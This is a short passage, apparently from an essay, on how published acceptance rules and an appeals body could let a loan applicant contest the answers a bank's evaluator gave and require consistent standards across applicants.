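If the bank published rules for which answers it accepts, Ben could argue that Chloe's distance was below the floor, or that she had given different answers for two people with identical files. An appeals body could examine her answers without showing them to him. It would have to apply the same standards to everybody, which would require some shared view of which differences between applicants matter for a loan.
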